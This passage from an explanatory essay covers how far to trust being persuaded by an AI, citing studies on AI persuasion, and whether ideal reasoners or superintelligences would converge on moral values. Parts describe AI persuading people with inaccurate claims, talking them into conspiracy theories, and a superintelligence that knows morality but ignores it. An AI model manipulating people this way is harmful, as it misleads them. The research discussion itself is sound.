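If the AI tries to persuade her, she can ask how often its arguments would convince her of a claim that was true, and how often of one that was false. Suppose that she starts at 0.5, and that the AI would convince her of 90% of the true claims it might argue for and 30% of the false ones. Once she finds herself convinced, her credence should be

P(true | convinced) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75.

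If the AI would convince her of 90% of the false claims too, her credence should stay at 0.5. If it convinced her of true claims less often than false ones, being convinced would be a reason to doubt the claim. But a convinced person won't usually feel only 75% sure, so she has to remember how easily she can be convinced and allow for it.

AI is already very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 listeners. In the first three, each listener rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and listeners weren't told whether they were talking to a human. The table shows how much further agreement moved than it did among listeners who chatted with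 an AI about something non-political.

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament for online workers | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the policy statements, researched them in advance and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent eight hours using a tool that showed what the AI would have written in their place. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21p on average, and professional canvassers by about 7p.

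Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers had it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

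The listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. How strongly they felt that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. This suggests that many listeners may accept true and false conclusions at similar rates, though it doesn't measure those rates directly, because policy statements are partly matters of value.

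Other studies support this. Hackenburg and others found in an earlier project, published in *Science* in 2025 with nearly 77,000 participants, that the training and prompting methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported experiments in 2026 in which an AI was about as good at talking people into conspiracy theories as at talking them out of them. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. So true claims can have an advantage, but here it came from an instruction to the AI, not from the audience's ability to spot falsehoods.

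Agreement from a single conversation may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

If an AI argued only for what it believed, its choice of side would be evidence. But someone who relied on that choice would be deferring to the AI, and would need the same grounds for trusting it as if it had given no arguments.

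She could have the AI argue for a mixture of true and false claims that researchers could settle and she couldn't, and measure how much more often it persuades her of the true ones. The debate trials did something similar. If judges choose correctly between two equally likely answers 88% of the time, an onlooker should raise their probability for the answer a judge chooses from 0.5 to 0.88. Michael's judges also did ten percentage points better after hearing both sides in a debate than after talking to a single adviser. Researchers have no answers about life on a distant planet to compare with her verdicts, so she would have to assume that she judges those arguments as well as she judges arguments about a story.

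## Would ideal reasoners agree on moral and philosophical questions?

Philosophers rarely have settled answers to check their judgement against, and they disagree about most of the central questions in their field. Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to take a survey in late 2020, and 1,785 completed it (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). The table shows the percentage who accepted or leaned towards each answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer or reject them all.

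| Question | Most common answer | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an external world that we can know about? | Yes (80%) | Reality is mental (7%) |
| Can two people with the same evidence rationally disagree? | Yes (70%) | No (19%) |
| Is there a god? | No (67%) | Yes (19%) |
| Is moral realism true? | Yes (62%) | No (26%) |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, and it is compatible with determinism (59%) | Yes, but it is not compatible with determinism (19%) |
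| Is the mind physical? | Yes (52%) | No (32%) |
| Is it permissible to eat meat? | Yes (48%) | No (45%) |
| Which theory of ethics is right? | Virtue ethics (37%) | Deontology (32%), consequentialism (31%) |

Moral realism is roughly the view that there are objective moral truths. The 70% who think that people with the same evidence can rationally disagree in effect reject the idea that every rational person should start from the same prior.

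Philosophers agreed more about some practical questions. 82% thought abortion was permissible in the first three months, and 75% thought capital punishment was impermissible. Yet they were split almost evenly over whether to judge actions by the character they show (virtue ethics), by duties (deontology) or by results (consequentialism). People with different moral theories can evidently reach the same verdict. But most of these philosophers teach at universities in a few countries, so they may agree more because they share a social world than because of the arguments.

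Bourget and Chalmers looked separately at people who had answered both their 2009 survey and the one eleven years later. Most positions gained or lost less than two percentage points in this group, which Bourget and Chalmers read as a sign that philosophers don't often change their minds. But these are net changes. If ten people had given up the view that the mind is physical and ten others had taken it up, the result would be zero.

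### Why philosophy settles fewer questions than mathematics

*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (Chalmers 2014) compares two lists of problems. In 1900 David Hilbert set 23 problems for mathematicians, who have clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), and have come close on almost none. The comparison is a little unfair, since Hilbert chose problems that were difficult but within reach, while Russell was introducing beginners to puzzles that had already lasted for centuries. Still, few people who know both fields would dispute that mathematicians have come to agree on more of their big questions than philosophers have.

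Chalmers's first explanation is that philosophers can usually reject each other's premises easily, whereas mathematicians start from axioms that their colleagues accept. For example, one well-known argument that consciousness isn't physical starts from the premise that we can conceive of a "zombie", a creature physically identical to a person but with no experiences. The second premise is that whatever we can conceive of is possible. If both premises are true, zombies are possible, and consciousness must be something over and above the physical facts. In the 2020 survey, 24% of philosophers accepted that zombies are possible, 37% said that they are conceivable but impossible, and 16% said that they aren't even conceivable. The argument has clarified what each side must accept or deny, but the two sides still disagree.

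Philosophers agree more about which theories are false than about which are true. Chalmers's example is the theory that knowledge is just justified true belief. Someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time, but doesn't seem to know it. The agreement is weaker than he suggests, though, because 24% of the philosophers who answered a 2020 survey question about knowledge still favoured the theory.

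*Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) also finds no convergence on the big questions, even though philosophers have long been publishing more and more, and suggests looking for progress within small research communities. Members of such a community may well agree more with each other, but that is partly because people who reject its starting assumptions tend to work elsewhere.

None of this shows that ideal reasoners would disagree. Chalmers thinks humans are too far from ideal for their disputes to prove much about what ideal reasoners would conclude. In his earlier book *Constructing the World*, he argued that someone who knew all the fundamental facts about nature and reasoned ideally could work out every other truth, including the philosophical ones. If he is right, ideal reasoners with that knowledge would agree wherever there is a truth to find. But philosophers dispute this claim. Colin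 McGinn and Peter van Inwagen suspect that humans aren't intelligent enough to answer the big questions. Chalmers considers this unproven, and adds that if they are right, more intelligent artificial beings might find the answers.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI since the 1990s, is less sure that ordinary intelligence would be enough. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), he suggests that philosophy is a slow but very general way of solving problems for which nobody has found a faster method. People seem to make progress with it, but nobody can explain how it works, so engineers can't program it and would struggle to check whether an AI had learned it. METR's finding that AI models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments fits this worry, though it concerns only current models.

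### What Bayes' rule can do with a moral claim

Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. In the survey, 56% of philosophers said one ought not to push him and 22% said one ought to. If "pushing him is wrong" is true or false, an ideal Bayesian can assign it a probability. For reasoners with a common prior, Aumann's theorem then applies to it as it would to a claim about rain.

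Without a common prior, they have to rely on evidence, and the usual evidence for a moral claim is that it seems true to people. Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a credence of 0.5 that pushing is wrong, and then learn that it seems wrong to most people. Alice thinks the probability of this is 0.9 if pushing is wrong and 0.3 if it isn't, so her credence rises to 0.75. Bob thinks evolution gave humans a horror of killing with their own hands, and that pushing would seem wrong to most people with probability 0.9 whether or not it is wrong, so his credence stays at 0.5. Asking a thousand more people wouldn't change his credence, and it shouldn't change Alice's much either if everyone's reaction has the same origin.

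When Ann and Ben disagreed about whether a source was honest, they could test the source on a question whose answer they knew. Alice and Bob can't easily test moral intuition this way, because their confidence in any answer they used for the test would rest on other moral intuitions. If they leave intuitions out, rival moral principles usually predict the same observations, so Alice and Bob can only use their priors to decide between them. An ideal Bayesian's knowledge of every logical truth would help only if moral principles followed from logic, and most philosophers doubt that they do.

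About 21% of the philosophers surveyed favoured non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements don't express beliefs. On one version, "stealing is wrong" expresses disapproval of stealing. Disapproval isn't a credence, so Bayes' rule can't update it. In 1944 the philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. In his example, two people plan to dine together, but one wants a restaurant with music and the other doesn't. They could agree on every fact about the town's restaurants and still disagree about where to eat.

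### The same beliefs and different choices

People with different values can disagree about what to do even if they agree on all the facts. Suppose Alice and Bob must decide whether to build a dam. Both have a credence of 0.9 that it would supply a poor region with electricity, and 0.7 that it would wipe out a species of frog. Both value the electricity at 10 units. Alice counts the loss of the frog as 5 units and Bob counts it as 20. The expected value of building is then

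Alice: 0.9 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = 5.5, Bob: 0.9 × 10 − 0.7 × 20 = −5.

Alice wants to build and Bob doesn't. Aumann's theorem has nothing left to do here, because their credences already match.

New information could still end the dispute over the dam. If a survey of the valley lowered Alice's and Bob's credence that the frog would go extinct to 0.4, Bob's figure would rise to 1 and he would vote to build too. But they would still differ as much as before in how they value the frog, so they might disagree again about the next project.

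People who share all their credences and values can still choose differently. In Newcomb's problem, a player may take only a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing $1,000. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. A player who treats the choice as evidence of what was predicted takes only the closed box, expecting $990,000 rather than the $11,000 expected from taking both. A player who considers only what the choice can cause takes both, because the money is already in place and the open box adds $1,000 whatever the closed box contains.

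Two ideal Bayesians who both wanted only money could therefore make opposite choices, since coherence and Bayes' rule don't determine which way of deciding is right. Among philosophers, 39% favour taking two boxes and 31% favour taking one.

### Reasons to expect moral views to converge

Many moral disputes, like the one about the dam, are partly about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. A superintelligence could presumably correct many factual mistakes of this kind, as well as errors of reasoning.

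Derek Parfit expected much more agreement. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would have similar moral beliefs if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences. He thought that the best versions of three rival traditions in ethics already led to the same principles, and described their followers as "climbing the same mountain on different sides". He also accepted that if people would still disagree deeply in ideal conditions, it would be hard to maintain that they can recognise moral truths by intuition.

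The claim is difficult to test because nobody has ever observed people in such conditions. It would also be merely true by definition if we treated continued disagreement as proof that somebody's judgement must be distorted. Parfit therefore needs a way to identify distortion that doesn't depend on the moral conclusion a person reaches.

Some people cite history as evidence for convergence, since much of the world has come to reject slavery and accept democracy. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that people today got their values from that same history, so we should expect them to approve of where it led. Pressure can also produce agreement. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890, after years of pressure from the US government and a revelation reported by the church's president, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Many groups also won better treatment by protesting, which chickens can't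 do and digital minds couldn't do if their designers had made them never complain.

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that a superintelligence might reason its way to ethical goals even if its makers gave it a trivial one, such as making as many paperclips as possible. His argument has four main steps.

1. Programmers can't spell out even this goal completely. They would have to settle whether staples count, for example, or clips too flimsy to hold paper. The AI therefore has to learn the details of its own goal.
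2. It does so by looking for the version of the goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants.
3. A coherent plan requires cooperation with one's future selves. But an AI can copy and modify itself, so it will see no sharp line between a future self and a separate descendant with the same goal.
4. It will see no sharp line between itself and its predecessors either, and these include the people who designed it. Their goals are similarly entangled with other people's. The AI therefore looks for a goal that fits with everyone's, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

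The fourth step seems the weakest. A daughter may know that her parents raised her to be a doctor and still coherently decide to be a musician. Knowing where a goal came from helps us work out what somebody meant by it, but doesn't oblige anyone to adopt that person's other goals. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at only about 30%. He concedes that his argument might not apply to an AI whose goal was simple enough to program exactly, such as making objects of one precisely specified shape and alloy.

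### Coherent agents with terrible goals

Immanuel Kant, and more recently Christine Korsgaard, argued that anyone who acts on consistent principles is thereby committed to morality. In a 1999 reply to Korsgaard, Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible. This Caligula makes no mistakes about facts or logic, and his plans never conflict. If such a person is possible, coherence alone can't bring everyone to the same values.

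Sharon Street accepts that such agents are possible and concludes that they make no mistake. On her view, what a person has reason to do depends on what that person already values. Her 2009 paper discusses Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday to avoid mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this plainly irrational, even though the man has no false beliefs.

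Street points out that an ordinary person who didn't care about pain on future Tuesdays would be in conflict with herself. She would book a painful operation for Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic, then try to cancel it when Tuesday came, so she would need to hire thugs to drag her there. Petersen takes this as evidence that coherence rules out more strange goals than we might expect. But Street also describes a creature that has evolved to be calm about pain every Tuesday, and that creature could be indifferent to future Tuesdays without inner conflict.

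Parfit could reply that Caligula, however coherent, fails to see that suffering gives him a reason to prevent it. On this view, Caligula isn't an ideal reasoner, because an ideal reasoner would see every reason there is. This view is consistent, but it makes moral insight part of what "ideal" means. Aumann's theorem doesn't require such insight, so Caligula could still be an ideal Bayesian.

Nick Bostrom makes a similar claim about AI. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could be combined with more or less any final goal. One argument for it is that a system that can work out which actions would produce the most happiness could also work out which would produce the most paperclips. There are a few exceptions. For example, an intelligent agent with the goal of being stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long.

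The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones companies will build. An AI that learns from human writing may pick up human values along with human knowledge. It is also conceivable that an AI needs philosophical skill to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this skill would lead any mind to the same goal. There is no good evidence for this, but we understand philosophical skill so poorly that the idea is hard to rule out.

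A superintelligence could also agree with us about morality and ignore it. Philosophers are almost evenly split on whether believing an act is wrong necessarily gives a person some motive to avoid it, with 41% saying yes and 39% saying no. If it doesn't, an AI could work out every moral truth and still go on making paperclips. Its moral beliefs would match those of an ideally informed human, but that agreement wouldn't make it safe.

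### What reflection leaves open

Someone who doubts that there are objective moral truths can still think that people make moral mistakes. On one popular view, what is good by a person's own standards is what an idealised version of that person would want after learning the facts and thinking for as long as necessary. Two people would then agree in the end if their idealised selves agreed.

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith objects that there are many ways to idealise someone, and they may give different results. One version of a woman might hear the arguments for utilitarianism and then spend a century among monks, while another did the reverse. Both would be well informed and thoughtful, but they might want different things. If no objective standard makes one procedure correct, she can choose between them only by her present attitudes, which may not favour one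 over the others.

A defender of idealisation could answer that the choice of procedure matters only where the results differ. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that advanced AI could let each person run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and by different methods. A person could then trust the conclusions that nearly all of these reflections supported. That seems reasonable, but it might give her no guidance on the hard questions.

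MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that different people would agree on enough after reflection. Even if two people both became utilitarians who valued only pleasant experience, they would still have to agree on which of a vast range of possible experiences were best, including kinds no human has had. They would also have to agree on which physical systems could have these experiences. People with other views would have further choices to make, such as how to trade one good against another. If there are no objective truths about these choices, MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason for everyone to make them the same way.

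MacAskill and Moorhouse find little reassurance in the fact that nearly everyone today values health and wealth. These are useful for almost any purpose, so people can all want them despite having very different ultimate values. Once everyone has plenty, someone who values pleasure might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who cares about satisfying preferences might consider almost worthless. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together, but after a hundred miles they would be far apart.

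The comparison assumes that reflection doesn't pull people towards a common destination, which is the point in dispute. Walkers who all head for the same summit get closer together as they go. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people are more likely to end up with the same beliefs if there are objective moral truths. But they expect most people to find the truth strange, so people might not act on it. If believing it would automatically motivate them to act, they might prefer not to learn it.

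### Bargaining instead of agreeing

People who never agree on values might still each get most of what they want. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a future in which most people want a fairly familiar kind of utopia, and a minority want as much well-being in the universe as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would consider the result nearly ideal. Similarly, people who valued only bliss and people who valued only wisdom could create a society whose members were both blissful and wise.

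MacAskill used to think that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. The essay's arguments raised his estimate to between 5% and 10%. He and Moorhouse believe that a very good future is a narrow target. If so, they think trade between groups with different values is the most likely way to reach it.

Trade works less well when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes. Two groups that both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, have little to offer each other. Either group might get a better deal from environmentalists, even though it shares more values with the other religious group.

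Bargaining also creates an opportunity for threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't. She could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Agreement about the facts wouldn't protect Bob and might make the threat work, since he has a reason to comply only if he believes Alice would carry it out.
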